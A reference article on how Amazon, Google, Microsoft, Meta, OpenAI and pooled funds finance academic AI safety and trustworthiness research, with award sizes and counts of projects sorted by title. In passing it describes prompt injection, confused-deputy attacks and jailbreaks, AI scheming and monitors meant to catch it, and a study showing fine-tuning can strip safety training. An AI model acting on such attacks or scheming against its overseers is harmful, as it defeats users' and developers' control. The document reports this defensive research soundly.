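# Amazon Research Awards and other company funding of academic AI safety research

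## What are the Amazon Research Awards, and which of them fund trustworthy AI?

The Amazon Research Awards (ARA) are grants that Amazon makes to university researchers, most of them computer scientists. A typical award is a single payment of $70,000 or $80,000 plus credit for Amazon's cloud service, enough to support one or two graduate students for a year. Amazon runs the program in cycles, lately two a year, and picks the topics for each cycle, such as cryptography, robotics, advertising and the security of AI systems. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have all run broadly similar academic grant programs. Only part of this money funds work on making AI safe or trustworthy, and funders use those words to mean different things.

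### How a company grant works

A company grant begins with a call for proposals, a public invitation to apply for money to work on topics the funder has named. An academic, who would lead the work as principal investigator, submits a few pages describing a project and its costs. Amazon staff read the proposals sent to the company. According to Amazon's FAQ as of April 2024, an internal awards panel replies about three months after the deadline and doesn't give unsuccessful applicants detailed reasons.

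Winners get an unrestricted gift, which is money a company gives a university for a researcher's work without a contract specifying what the researcher must deliver or who owns the results. The paperwork is light. Under guidance the University of Washington (2026) approved in April, a designated officer in the fundraising department signs Amazon's gift letter, and the money goes into the researcher's existing gift fund or a broader one belonging to their unit.

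Many awards also include cloud credits, which are prepaid use of Amazon's computing service. Credits are useful to anyone who trains or runs large models, but researchers can't spend them elsewhere or use them to pay students, so it makes sense to count them separately from cash.

Near-term trustworthiness research, one of two broad kinds of AI safety research, studies the fairness, privacy, security and reliability of AI systems in use or about to be deployed. Guofei Gu of Texas A&M University won an award in the fall 2025 cycle for a project of this kind, "New Benchmark and Defense on Prompt Injection in Agentic AI Systems". Agentic AI systems plan and take actions, such as using software tools, with little human direction. Companies that sell them already face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the system will read, hoping that the system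 will follow them.

Catastrophic-risk alignment research tries to keep very capable AI systems from pursuing goals that their developers did not intend and that could cause severe harm. The closest example from the same cycle is Lu Wang's project at the University of Michigan, "Benchmarking and Monitoring Multi-Agent Scheming". In alignment research, "scheming" means that an AI system pursues aims it hides from the people overseeing it.

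### What Amazon pays and what it asks for

Amazon sets award amounts separately for each call and states them as averages ("no more than $80,000 USD on average"), so one project can get more than the ceiling if another gets less. The spring 2026 figures come from Amazon's *AWS Agentic AI call for proposals* (2026; AWS is Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud division) and from a copy of the security call on the grant-listing site Granted AI. The 2020 figures come from Amazon's *AI for Information Security call for proposals* and *AWS AI call for proposals* (2020). Amazon's *Build on Trainium* (2025), a call for work on the company's own AI chip, offered credits and no cash.

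| Call | Cycle | Cash ceiling | Credit ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Information Security | 2020 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| AWS AI | 2020 | $70,000 | $100,000 |
| Build on Trainium: Responsible AI | Fall 2025 | none | $50,000, or $250,000 "and beyond" |
| AI for Information Security | Spring 2026 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| AWS Agentic AI | Spring 2026 | $70,000 | $50,000 |

The maximum cash award for security research was the same in 2026 as in 2020, while the credits doubled. After inflation, the cash pays for less of a student's time than it did in 2020.

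Applicants cannot budget for overhead, the amount a university adds to a grant to cover administration and buildings. Nearly all of the gift therefore goes to the project, and the university has to pay for administration and buildings from other funds.

Amazon formally asks for little in return for an award. According to the FAQ, an award involves no transfer or license of intellectual property. Amazon encourages winners to publish and to release their code, and neither the FAQ nor the 2026 agentic call gives the company a say over papers before publication. The panel assigns each project a research contact, an Amazon employee who offers advice, and the researchers are supposed to keep in regular touch with this person. Winners also tell Amazon about their papers, talks and code releases, and fill in surveys or progress reports. They get no access to Amazon's private data.

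A less generous term in the FAQ says that Amazon may later pursue similar ideas itself without owing the applicant anything, and proposals must contain nothing confidential. A rejected applicant has therefore described an idea to Amazon's scientists and has no claim on it. That seems a small but real drawback for a four-page proposal.

The calls also encourage applicants to use Amazon's products. In the spring 2026 agentic call, Amazon said it would judge proposals on scientific quality and potential impact on the research community, and it required applicants to list the AWS machine-learning tools they would use. In the Trainium call, one of the selection criteria was the applicant's intention to use novel AI hardware, primarily Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips.

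### The trust-related calls from 2020 to 2026

In the 2020 ARA cycle, which absorbed a separate AWS program for machine-learning research, Amazon made 100 awards at 59 universities, nearly twice as many awards as the year before. The calls already included AI for Information Security, whose topics that year were mostly about using machine learning to protect other systems: detecting cloud intrusions, analyzing malware, and finding vulnerabilities. Some of the funding for fairness research came from a separate program that Amazon ran with the US National Science Foundation. The proposal template from Amazon (2020) has a section where applicants declare earlier Amazon funding, including any from that program.

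In spring 2022, ARA had a separate call for fairness research, "Alexa – Fairness in AI". That cycle had only 29 recipients across five calls. Amazon did not sort the list of recipients by call, but three projects have fairness or bias in their titles. In one of them, Omer Levy of Tel Aviv University proposed using instructions in ordinary language to explain and reduce biases in large language models.

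Amazon then dropped the fairness call. It named 75 recipients for fall 2024 under five calls (AWS AI, AWS Cryptography, Automated Reasoning, Sustainability and AI for Information Security). The two cycles of 2025 had no fairness call either, so an applicant with a fairness project would have had to submit it under another call. Boston University's *Funding Opportunity* (2025), a notice to staff about the spring 2025 cycle, still includes "fairness in artificial intelligence" in its general list of areas that ARA funds.

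Amazon issued its first call for proposals on agentic AI in spring 2025 and announced 63 recipients for that cycle across all its calls. The agentic call funded 27 projects, counting shared ones once, and about five have titles plainly about safety or security. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University won for "OpenAgentSafety", on measuring and reducing the harms of AI agents, and Nika Haghtalab of the University of California, Berkeley, for "Multi-Agent AI Alignment". Most of the others are about making agents more capable or applying them to areas such as power systems, physics or wireless networks.

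Amazon invited alignment research most explicitly in its fall 2025 Trainium call. The call was about responsible AI, which Amazon defines by eight properties, including fairness, explainability, controllability and governance. The first of its five priority topics was "AI safety and alignment". That topic included superalignment, which usually means aligning AI systems more capable than the people supervising them, and scalable oversight, meaning ways to keep human control over systems as they become more capable. It also included robustness, privacy and bias. Three of the other four topics were languages other than English, smaller and cheaper models, and synthetic data, so "responsible AI" covered much work that few people would call safety.

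Amazon issued no call by that name in spring 2026. The University of Washington guidance lists seven calls for that cycle: two on Trainium, and one each on agentic AI, information security, robotics, "Amazon Security" and "Amazon 2030". For the agentic AI call, Amazon named four main areas (low-code tools for building agents, productivity software, multi-agent systems, and scientific discovery) and included "Safety and responsible AI for agentic behavior" in a list of other welcome topics.

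Meanwhile, the AI for Information Security call had kept its name but changed in content. The spring 2026 version, as copied by Granted AI, still covers malware and anomaly detection, but a large part of it is now about protecting AI systems themselves: controlling what an agent may access, stopping leaks of training data from finished models, and preventing "confused deputy" attacks, in which an outsider tricks an agent into using its legitimate permissions on the outsider's behalf. This is near-term trustworthiness research, though the call doesn't use that name. *Call for Proposals, AI for Information Security (Spring 2026)* (2026), Effective Altruism's listing for people looking for high-impact work, tags the call "AI safety & policy".

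Amazon promised its spring 2026 decisions for August, but no public list of the winners appears to exist as of early December 2026. The fall 2026 calls opened on October 1 and closed on November 11 (Amazon, 2026). If Amazon follows a timetable similar to the previous year's, it will publish the results around May 2027.

### Sorting the fall 2025 awards

The fall 2025 cycle is the latest with a full list of projects, so it best shows what ARA funds in practice. An early copy of the announcement, the University of Washington's *Amazon Research Awards recipients announced* (2026), has 68 recipients. Amazon now reports 70, but its tables list 71 names. Seven projects have two recipients each, so the 71 names represent 64 projects.

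The categories below are this reference's, not Amazon's, and projects are sorted by title alone. A project counts as near-term trustworthiness or security if its title is about protecting a system or its data, or about making an AI system fair, private or reliable. It counts as catastrophic-risk alignment if its title is about AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, or about controlling systems more capable than their overseers. All other projects fall into neither category. Cryptography projects would otherwise far outnumber the rest of the near-term group, so the table has one column for near-term projects about AI systems and another for other security projects, including those that use AI as a security tool.

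| Call | Projects | Near-term: AI systems | Near-term: other security | Catastrophic-risk alignment | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Information Security | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Automated Reasoning | 22 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 19 |
| AWS Agentic AI | 19 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| AWS Cryptography | 16 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity and Anti-Abuse | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Devices Sustainability | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
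| Total | 64 | 10 | 18 | 1 | 35 |

Of the 64 projects, 28 are about near-term trustworthiness or security, but only ten of those are about AI systems. The ten include Gu's prompt-injection project, watermarks for the output of language models, privacy for agents that companies share, and machine unlearning, which means making a trained model forget particular data. Most of the projects in the "neither" column are either tools for proving that ordinary software is correct or agents for some practical job, such as designing catalysts or chips.

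A title is only a rough guide to a year's work, so a few of these projects could belong in other columns. Wang's project is in the alignment column only because its title includes the word "scheming". If it is about something like shopping agents that collude on prices, it addresses a near-term product problem, and the alignment column has no projects.

Yael Kalai's project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, "Enhancing AI Safety Using Cryptography", is harder to place, since "AI safety" covers both near-term and alignment research. Cryptography might let a company prove which model it ran on a customer's data, and it might equally help people check the work of a system they don't trust. The project is in the near-term column because of the call that funded it. Amazon's *AWS Cryptography call for proposals* (2025) gives its purpose as protecting users' applications and data, and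 its list of topics begins with proofs and optimizations for cryptographic protocols. The call is weak evidence of what Kalai will do. Moving the project to the alignment column would bring that column to two out of 64.

The automated reasoning projects make a bigger difference to the near-term total. Proving that a program does what it should is reliability research, and counting all of it would move 19 projects from "neither" to near-term, raising that total from 28 to 47. This count excludes them because they deal with the reliability of ordinary software, not of AI systems. The alignment column hardly changes either way.

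The main list leaves out awards from the Trainium call on responsible AI, which mentions superalignment. Amazon announced those separately, with 34 recipients and 32 projects. By the same rule, 20 projects are near-term trustworthiness or security, 12 are neither, and none is clearly catastrophic-risk alignment. No title contains "superalignment" or "oversight", and two projects use "alignment" to mean fitting a model to different people's preferences or the needs of different languages. Jun Wu's "Bigger Models, Bigger Risks?" at Michigan State University, which studies how safety changes as language models grow, is probably the closest to catastrophic risk. Perhaps few alignment researchers applied because the award offered credits on an unfamiliar chip and no money for a student, or perhaps the panel preferred other work. The rejected proposals would be needed to tell.

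Amazon does not give the total amount awarded in the cycle, so any figure is an estimate. University of Central Florida's *Call for proposals* (2025) lists the usual cash award for fall 2025 as $70,000 to $80,000, and the most offered in any call as $100,000. At $80,000 for each of 64 projects, the main list comes to about $5.1 million. It could plausibly come to at most $7.1 million, if Amazon paid $100,000 to each of the 71 people named. The Trainium awards add no cash, but their credits could have a face value of $8 million if every project got $250,000.

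By the same estimate, the ten projects on the trustworthiness of AI systems received at most about $800,000 in total. The single project on scheming probably received $70,000 or $80,000. Amazon funds some alignment research outside ARA, but this was the only cash award on the program's main list for that cycle that clearly went to alignment research.

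## How do the academic awards of Google, Microsoft and Meta compare?

Google, Microsoft and Meta have all made academic awards of roughly the same size as Amazon's, and all three have funded some work on making AI fair, private or secure. They have funded this work less steadily than Amazon. Google's 2026 call covered only quantum computing. Microsoft replaced a program of 200 projects with one of 12. Meta issued several calls on fairness, privacy, misinformation and AI ethics from 2019 to 2022, but has issued few academic calls on any topic since.

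In the table, Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, and "integrity" is Meta's word for dealing with misinformation, hate speech and similar abuse.

| Program | Latest awards | Size of award | Projects | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Research Scholar | 2025 | about $58,000 on average | 81 | Google has shifted its focus |
| Google Academic Research Awards | 2025 | up to $100,000 | 56 | 2026 call for quantum computing only |
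| Microsoft Accelerating Foundation Models Research | began 2023 | use of AI models on Azure | 200 | ended |
| Microsoft Agentic AI Research and Innovation | current | not stated | 12 | running |
| Microsoft Research Fellowship | 2026 | $17,000 to $47,000 | not stated | 2026 selection over |
| Meta fairness and privacy tools | 2021 | up to $100,000 | 6 | closed |
| Meta integrity research | 2022 call | $1 million in all | 11 | not renewed in 2023 |
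| Meta language-model evaluation | 2024 | up to $200,000, with overhead | 4 | closed |
| Meta neuromotor control and ethics | 2025 call | $150,000 | 6 | closed |

### Google

Google supported early-career academics through its Research Scholar Program for five years. In *Beyond the Research Scholar program*, Gardner (2025) reported that Google spent nearly $23 million on 400 projects, an average of about $57,500 each. In August 2025 Google added $4.7 million for 81 projects, or about $58,000 each. An Amazon Research Award is usually worth more, even without counting its cloud credits.

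Gardner, a program manager at Google, also wrote that the company's focus was moving beyond individual faculty to "the entire research ecosystem". In practice that means organizations and research networks. Her example was a $20 million fund for AI and science at Google.org, the company's charitable arm. Google still funded individuals, however. A month earlier, in *A new award from Google for ML and systems pioneers in academia*, Vahdat (2025) had announced awards to more than 50 assistant professors at 27 US universities.

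The Google Academic Research Awards (GARA), which began in 2024, are closer to ARA because Google sets the topics for each cycle. In *Introducing the first Google Academic Research Award winners*, Gardner and Grainger (2024) announced 95 projects in six areas, with up to $150,000 for each recipient. Google's list of winners puts 21 of those projects under trust and safety and 30 under "society-centered AI", together more than half the total.

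The trust and safety projects in that cycle were mostly about protecting people online from harms such as fake cancer treatments, sextortion and scams. Only a few were about the behavior of AI models, such as Sharon Levy's project at Rutgers University on bias in what language models refuse to do. Society-centered AI was broader still, and included live descriptions of scenes for blind people and a translation system for English, Nepali and Tamang.

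The 2025 cycle was smaller. Google funded 56 projects, with a maximum of $100,000, and paired each winner with a sponsor from its research staff. If the limits applied per project, the most Google could have spent fell from about $14 million to $5.6 million.

Two of the three topics in 2025, quantum neuroscience and "AI for privacy, safety, and security", were new. Under the safety topic, Google mainly wanted researchers to use advanced AI to protect people and computer systems. Google's call, *AI for Privacy, Safety, and Security*, lists suggested topics that include finding software vulnerabilities, monitoring networks and preventing fraud. It mentions alignment once, alongside watermarking, as an example of a safeguard that might keep attackers from misusing AI.

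The 20 winning projects under this topic fit that description. Sorted by title under the same rule as the Amazon projects, nine are about the trustworthiness of AI systems, nine are about other security, two are neither, and none is clearly catastrophic-risk alignment research. The first nine include Vitaly Shmatikov's project at Cornell University on protecting AI agents from manipulation and Florian Tramèr's at ETH Zurich on language models' ability to invade people's privacy. Two of the nine are borderline: a method for auditing how malicious people might use generative AI, and a project on model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and where it fails. Moving them to "neither" would leave seven.

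Another 26 projects were in trust, safety, security and privacy research, and most of these are about users. Six titles mention scams and three mention AI companions. Google gave the remaining ten awards to quantum neuroscience projects, which study quantum effects in living things. One of them is about fruit flies recovering from anesthesia. Judging by their titles, none of the 2025 GARA projects was about keeping AI systems from pursuing unintended goals.

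In 2026 Google dropped the safety topics altogether. It took applications from June 26 to August 7 for quantum computing alone. Google's *Application Companion*, a guide for applicants, has four headings for scoring:

- the record of the faculty member, including open-source work and community engagement;
- the merit of the research, which includes its fit with "Google's current areas of interest";
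- the clarity of the proposal;
- its fit with Google's AI principles, the company's published commitments on how it develops AI.

Under the last heading, reviewers assess whether the work contributes to the principles as well as whether it breaches them. Google tries to have both an expert in the field and non-experts read each proposal. Under these criteria, a good proposal has little chance if Google has lost interest in its subject, and that interest can change quickly. The guide still included high-scoring sample answers from earlier cycles about teenagers and generative AI, fairness in machine learning and online grooming, but none of those projects would have been eligible for the 2026 call.

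Google has not ruled out another safety call, and on the page for its 2025 call it suggests checking back later. It also supports some academic safety research through joint calls, such as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*.

### Microsoft

Microsoft used the language of alignment earlier and more prominently in its awards than Amazon or Google did in theirs. It launched Accelerating Foundation Models Research (AFMR) in April 2023. Foundation models are large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. The first of the program's three goals, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*, was to "align AI with shared human goals, values, and preferences". The other two were better interaction between people and AI, and faster discovery in the natural sciences.

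Microsoft's grants gave academics access through Azure to advanced models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. They were in effect grants of cloud credits, though Microsoft put no dollar value on them. Many university researchers lacked such access and had to queue for shared computers that were too weak to run large models. Microsoft's *AI ‘for all’* reports that the program had 200 projects at universities in 15 countries, on subjects from astronomy to traffic monitoring.

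Microsoft defined alignment very broadly. The projects it listed under that goal included a chatbot at Alabama A&M University to help researchers use environmental data and a tool at the University of North Texas for inspecting how wireless networks allocate capacity. Most of the others are recognizably about trustworthy AI, but they address near-term problems such as bias in generated images, false statements, and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

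Mengye Ren's project at New York University came closer to alignment research. Ren asked whether a company could keep retraining a model for individual users without the model losing the values it had learned, and proposed a safety review after each round of retraining. At the University of Oxford, Hannah Rose Kirk and Scott Hale studied whose values a model should have. They surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries about what they wanted from language models, then had them talk with several models and rate the replies. The work won an award from the foundation behind NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Their study is alignment research in an ordinary sense, but it has little to do with systems that might escape human control.

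AFMR has ended. Its successor, Agentic AI Research and Innovation (AARI), is about AI agents, and one of its three goals is safety and responsibility. Microsoft lists 12 projects and names an academic and a Microsoft researcher for each. It doesn't state the size of the awards or how it chose the winners.

By title, five of the 12 are near-term trustworthiness research on AI systems and seven are neither. The five are:

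- "AgentGuard", on early warnings for agents that run on Azure;
- "Agentic Verifiers", on making reasoning models provably safe;
- "CuRA", on agents that behave safely in different cultures;
- "Quantifying and Mitigating Emerging Risks in Multi-Agent Collaboration";
- "Towards the Psychological Security of Agentic AI".

The project on emerging risks, led by Diyi Yang of Stanford University, is the most likely to include alignment research. It would if the risks include agents that collude against their users, but that isn't clear from the title. A sixth project, on "robust generalization", could count as reliability research, although training agents in more environments sounds mainly like a way to make them more capable. Without it, five of the 12 projects is still a higher share than in Amazon's fall 2025 agentic call, where five of 19 were about security, trustworthiness or alignment.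 With only 12 projects, one or two different choices would change that comparison.

Microsoft's pairing of winners with its researchers probably matters more to them than a research contact at Amazon does, because the Microsoft researcher appears as a partner in the project, while the Amazon contact gives advice. The partnership gives an academic more access to people who build agents and gives Microsoft a closer view of the work.

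The Microsoft Research Fellowship goes furthest in this direction. For 2026, Microsoft researchers wrote a set of "research challenges" and invited faculty, postdocs and PhD students to propose work only on those challenges. Microsoft calls these employees the principal investigators, a title that other company programs give to the academic. They and their colleagues review the proposals for past accomplishments, potential impact and fit with the challenge.

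Microsoft pays $47,000 per fellow in the United States or Canada, $27,000 in Europe and $17,000 in the other eligible regions. These amounts include money for visits to Microsoft's labs. The payment is an unrestricted gift to the university, and Microsoft doesn't claim intellectual property or require an account of how the money is spent. These financial terms are as loose as Amazon's, but Microsoft limits the choice of research question much more.

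The challenge closest to AI safety, from Hanna Wallach, Miro Dudik and Xiaoyuan Yi of Microsoft, is about evaluation. It responds to a common complaint that nobody knows what a score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI models, reveals beyond the test itself. The researchers want to borrow from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits, which treats an ability as something hidden that shows up in a pattern of answers. They want to treat a model's capabilities, safety risks and values the same way, so that testers could predict something about its behavior in situations that no benchmark covers.

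The mathematics of psychometrics can't be applied directly to AI models, because it usually relies on many people answering a few questions, whereas AI evaluators have a few models answering hundreds of thousands. The fellows would therefore have to extend the methods with newer statistical tools. If this worked, it would help with product testing first. It could also help alignment researchers study dispositions that a model rarely displays, but the challenge description doesn't discuss this use.

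### Meta

Meta, called Facebook until October 2021, used to publish more calls for research on the social effects of its technology than any other company discussed here. It called them requests for proposals, and each had its own budget and judges.

Facebook's AI ethics calls were small. The first, in India in 2019, funded six institutions. Facebook staff drew up a shortlist and an external board made the final selection, which companies rarely allow. In December 2019 Facebook opened its *Ethics in AI Research Initiative for the Asia Pacific request for proposals*, for projects of up to six months with budgets of up to $30,000. Facebook (2020) announced eight winners in June 2020, including Robert Sparrow's team at Monash University, for work on opaque AI systems in emergency medicine.

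Research on misinformation got far more money. Facebook (2020) committed $2 million to research on misinformation and polarization, and more than 1,000 teams applied. *Announcing the winners of Facebook's request for proposals on misinformation and polarization* (Grant, 2020) lists 25 winners, about one in 40 applicants, for an average of $80,000 each. Members of the company's research and policy teams chose them. The next round had $1 million for 19 winners out of 446 proposals, according to Holder, in *Communication Faculty Receive 2 Facebook Research Awards*. The 2022 round again offered $1 million, and Meta picked 11 winners from 503 proposals.

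The call most like today's trustworthy-AI research was Facebook's 2021 *Building Tools to Enhance Transparency in Fairness and Privacy request for proposals*. It offered up to six unrestricted gifts of up to $100,000 for tools to monitor AI systems for privacy leaks, unfairness and safety problems. Facebook wrote that the tools should not necessarily need the consent of whoever runs the system, which is surprising from a company under as much scrutiny as it was then. An academic could in principle have used the money to build a tool for auditing Facebook.

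Meta's *Announcing the winners of the Building Tools to Enhance Transparency in Fairness* (2021) reports only 50 proposals for six awards, so the odds of winning were much better than for misinformation. Judging by their titles, all six winning projects were near-term trustworthiness research. The winners included Reza Shokri at the National University of Singapore, for auditing machine-learning models for privacy, and Sharon Li at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, for protecting neural networks from inputs unlike their training data. Meta put more money into problems tied to its main product, social media. Its three rounds on misinformation and related problems cost $4 million, while these six awards cost at most $600,000.

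Meta ran other calls in these years. One offered three awards of about $50,000 for work on fairness in two-sided markets, according to Larder (2022) in *Meta*, a notice to researchers at Dalhousie University. In these markets, a platform brings together groups such as buyers and sellers. Another call, held annually, covered people's expectations of digital privacy. Protti (2022), in *Announcing the winners of the 2022 People’s Expectations and Experiences with Digital*, named the winners of its third round that December.

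After that the series seems to have stopped. Meta said in *Announcing the winners of the 2022 Foundational Integrity Research request for proposals* (March 2023) that it would not offer the integrity call that year, but gave no reason. There is no sign of a fourth privacy round either, and Meta is not accepting applications for PhD fellowships, according to its page for fellows.

Meta's next substantial offer to academics was its *Large Language Model (LLM) Evaluation Research Grant* in August 2024, with up to four awards of $200,000 for tests of models' complex reasoning, emotional and social intelligence, and agentic behavior. These awards were larger than the earlier ones but came with more conditions. Winners had to present their work at a workshop in London and accept a research contract that Meta would not negotiate, although the contract did require open publication of the results.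 The $200,000 also included overhead, so a university that adds 60% for overhead would have $125,000 left for the research.

This call mentioned safety only briefly, in phrases about human values across languages and the "safety settings" of agents. Meta's reviewers chose four finalists. Their projects cover knowledge of different regions, legal and other reasoning, visual agents, and programming, and all four fall under "neither".

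Meta's 2025 grants for uses of Llama, its family of AI models, also went to at least one university. The company's *Fostering Innovation and Economic Opportunity* (2025) lists among the recipients a group at the University of Padova that uses Llama to design antibiotics, which is not safety research.

In the summer of 2025, Meta did include ethics in a call about a different technology, its wristband that reads the electrical signals of the muscles so that the wearer can control a computer with very small movements. The *Request for Proposals* asked for research on how people learn to use such controls. Every proposal had to include an ethics component and a plan for scientists and ethicists to work together. The ethical topics included privacy, users' control over the technology, and whether it works for a wide range of people.

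More than 70 teams applied, and six won $150,000 each, according to Meta's *Six Teams Receive Funding to Tackle Innovation in Neuromotor Control and Ethics*. The money was an unrestricted gift, and the researchers own their data and results. At the University of Central Florida, an ethicist will work inside the engineering lab and examine what muscle data might reveal about a person. Meta made the involvement of ethicists a condition of funding, which is a stronger requirement than anything in Amazon's or Google's recent calls, but it applies to research on wristbands. None of the six projects is mainly about AI safety.

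Some listings suggest that Meta currently offers funding for AI safety research. Granted AI's *Meta Research Awards* describes periodic awards for red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and the safety of language models, but the "official" text it reproduces is from Secure the Internet Grants, an old Meta call that has closed. Another version of the listing draws on a directory entry for "Meta Responsible AI Research Awards" of up to $150,000. No page from Meta appears to confirm that such a program exists, so academics should check with the company before writing a proposal.

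## Which company money goes to alignment and catastrophic risk?

AI companies have paid for a good deal of outside research on alignment, but mostly through programs separate from their regular calls for academic proposals. OpenAI opened the best known of these programs at the end of 2023. Most of the money announced since then has gone into pooled funds, run by a separate organization with money from several companies, foundations or governments.

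### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, offered $10 million for research on the safety of AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* lists grants of $100,000 to $2 million for academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. It also lists a one-year fellowship of $150,000 for graduate students, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. The $100,000 minimum grant equaled the largest cash award in any of Amazon's fall 2025 calls.

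It isn't clear how much of this was company money. A commenter on the forum thread *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote, without giving a source, that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk about the OpenAI team's research, Burns (2023) mentioned more than $2 million in prizes. That money later went into the grants instead.

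OpenAI wanted research on several ways around a weakness in how companies train models. People rate a model's answers, and the training rewards the kind of answer they rate highly. If a future model wrote a million lines of complicated code, the raters could not tell whether it was safe to run, so their ratings would be unreliable.

One was weak-to-strong generalization, which concerns what a capable model learns from a weaker supervisor. Researchers had no superhuman model to study, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor. In OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised the much stronger GPT-4. GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, which was still short of its full ability, and did well even on hard problems that its supervisor had failed.

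Another main topic was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI suggested using it to build a lie detector that would look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity. The third was scalable oversight, for which OpenAI wanted ways to use AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems. For example, one model might point out a flaw in another's code, so that a person would only have to judge whether the flaw was real.

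OpenAI set light conditions, asking winners for a brief email every quarter and expecting them to make their results public. It planned to invite them to an online workspace with its own researchers. It also hoped to pay fellows their computing money directly, so that the students rather than their universities would decide how to use it. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment.

OpenAI's pages about the program date from before the awards, and an official list of winners or count of applicants is hard to find. The budget would have covered 100 grants of the smallest size or five of the largest. A few winners can be identified from acknowledgements in their papers. One contributor to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of research questions, thanked OpenAI for a Superalignment grant. So did two researchers on Qi, Panda and colleagues' *Safety Alignment Should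 Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024).

Qi and Panda's team argued that safety training is easy to undo because it mostly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a model's reply, so an attacker who changes the opening can often get the rest. When they trained one of Meta's Llama 2 models further on just 100 harmful questions and answers, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they repeated the training with a rule that held the first five tokens close to the original model's and left later ones much freer, the success rate was 4.6%. The rule usually reduced the models' usefulness only slightly, although the Llama model solved 37.4% of a set of math problems after training with the rule and 41.7% after training without it.

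This work is useful and concerns models that companies had already released. The team suggested using the method in OpenAI's own service for customizing models. Under the rule this reference applied to Amazon's awards, the work would probably count as near-term trustworthiness research, although the grant was for the safety of superhuman AI.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024. The company had hoped to continue the student fellowship beyond the first year, but there is no sign that it did, or that it held a second round of grants. The nearest successor is a fellowship that runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, fellows get a monthly stipend, computing and mentoring, and OpenAI expects each to produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. A fellowship of this length may suit an individual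 between jobs, but it can't support a university lab for several years.

### The pooled funds

The table's main sources are the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*.

| Fund | Total | Company backers | Size of grant | Run by | Next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
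| AI Safety Fund | over $10 million | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | over $450,000 on average in the latest group | Frontier Model Forum | no date given |
| Alignment Project | over £27 million | AWS, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | £50,000 to £1 million | UK AI Security Institute | unlikely in 2026 |
| Multi-agent safety fund | $10 million | Google DeepMind, Google.org | up to $1 million | Schmidt Sciences | none mentioned |

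**The AI Safety Fund** began in late 2023 with money from the four companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and from philanthropic donors including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum doesn't list Amazon among the donors. The Meridian Institute, a separate organization, ran the fund until it announced its own closure in June 2025. The Forum then took over, which makes the fund less independent of the donor companies than it was at the start.

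The latest 11 grantees, only four of them universities, shared more than $5 million. The Forum chose them from over 100 proposals in a review it calls rigorous, but it doesn't name the reviewers. Apollo Research's project, building monitors to catch scheming by AI agents, is the most clearly about alignment. A project on overseeing networks of agents may also count as alignment. Many of the other projects are about people misusing AI for biological or cyber attacks. These are catastrophic risks, but they are a different problem from alignment, because a model that helps someone design a pathogen may be doing what its user wants.

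The Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. Less than half of the fund remains, unless it is much larger than $10 million, because an earlier group of grantees also received a share.

**The Alignment Project** is the largest of the three funds and the one most clearly about alignment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million. According to its *Our priority research areas*, the institute wants research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and on how to design systems that don't attempt them.

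The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or roughly one in 13 applications. If the 60 projects share £27 million, the average grant is £450,000, equal to seven or eight Amazon awards.

Some of the winning projects would not easily fit a call about cloud security or business agents. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should give it less opportunity to deceive. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying rules and incentives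 for AI systems, including what a designer can achieve by making a system forget things. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers could better predict what kind of model training will produce.

The donors may have some say in who wins. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each shortlisted applicant works on the proposal for four weeks with a "research sponsor", and a panel independent of these sponsors then assesses it. Each funder may also score applications by its own criteria before the final decision. AWS and Anthropic were backers from the start, so they could have done this, but whether they did isn't public. OpenAI joined later. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money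 did not influence the selection and only let the institute fund more of the proposals that reviewers had already vetted.

Winners also face more paperwork than they would with a company gift. The institute normally pays monthly for completed work after receiving progress reports, and it reviews a final report at the end.

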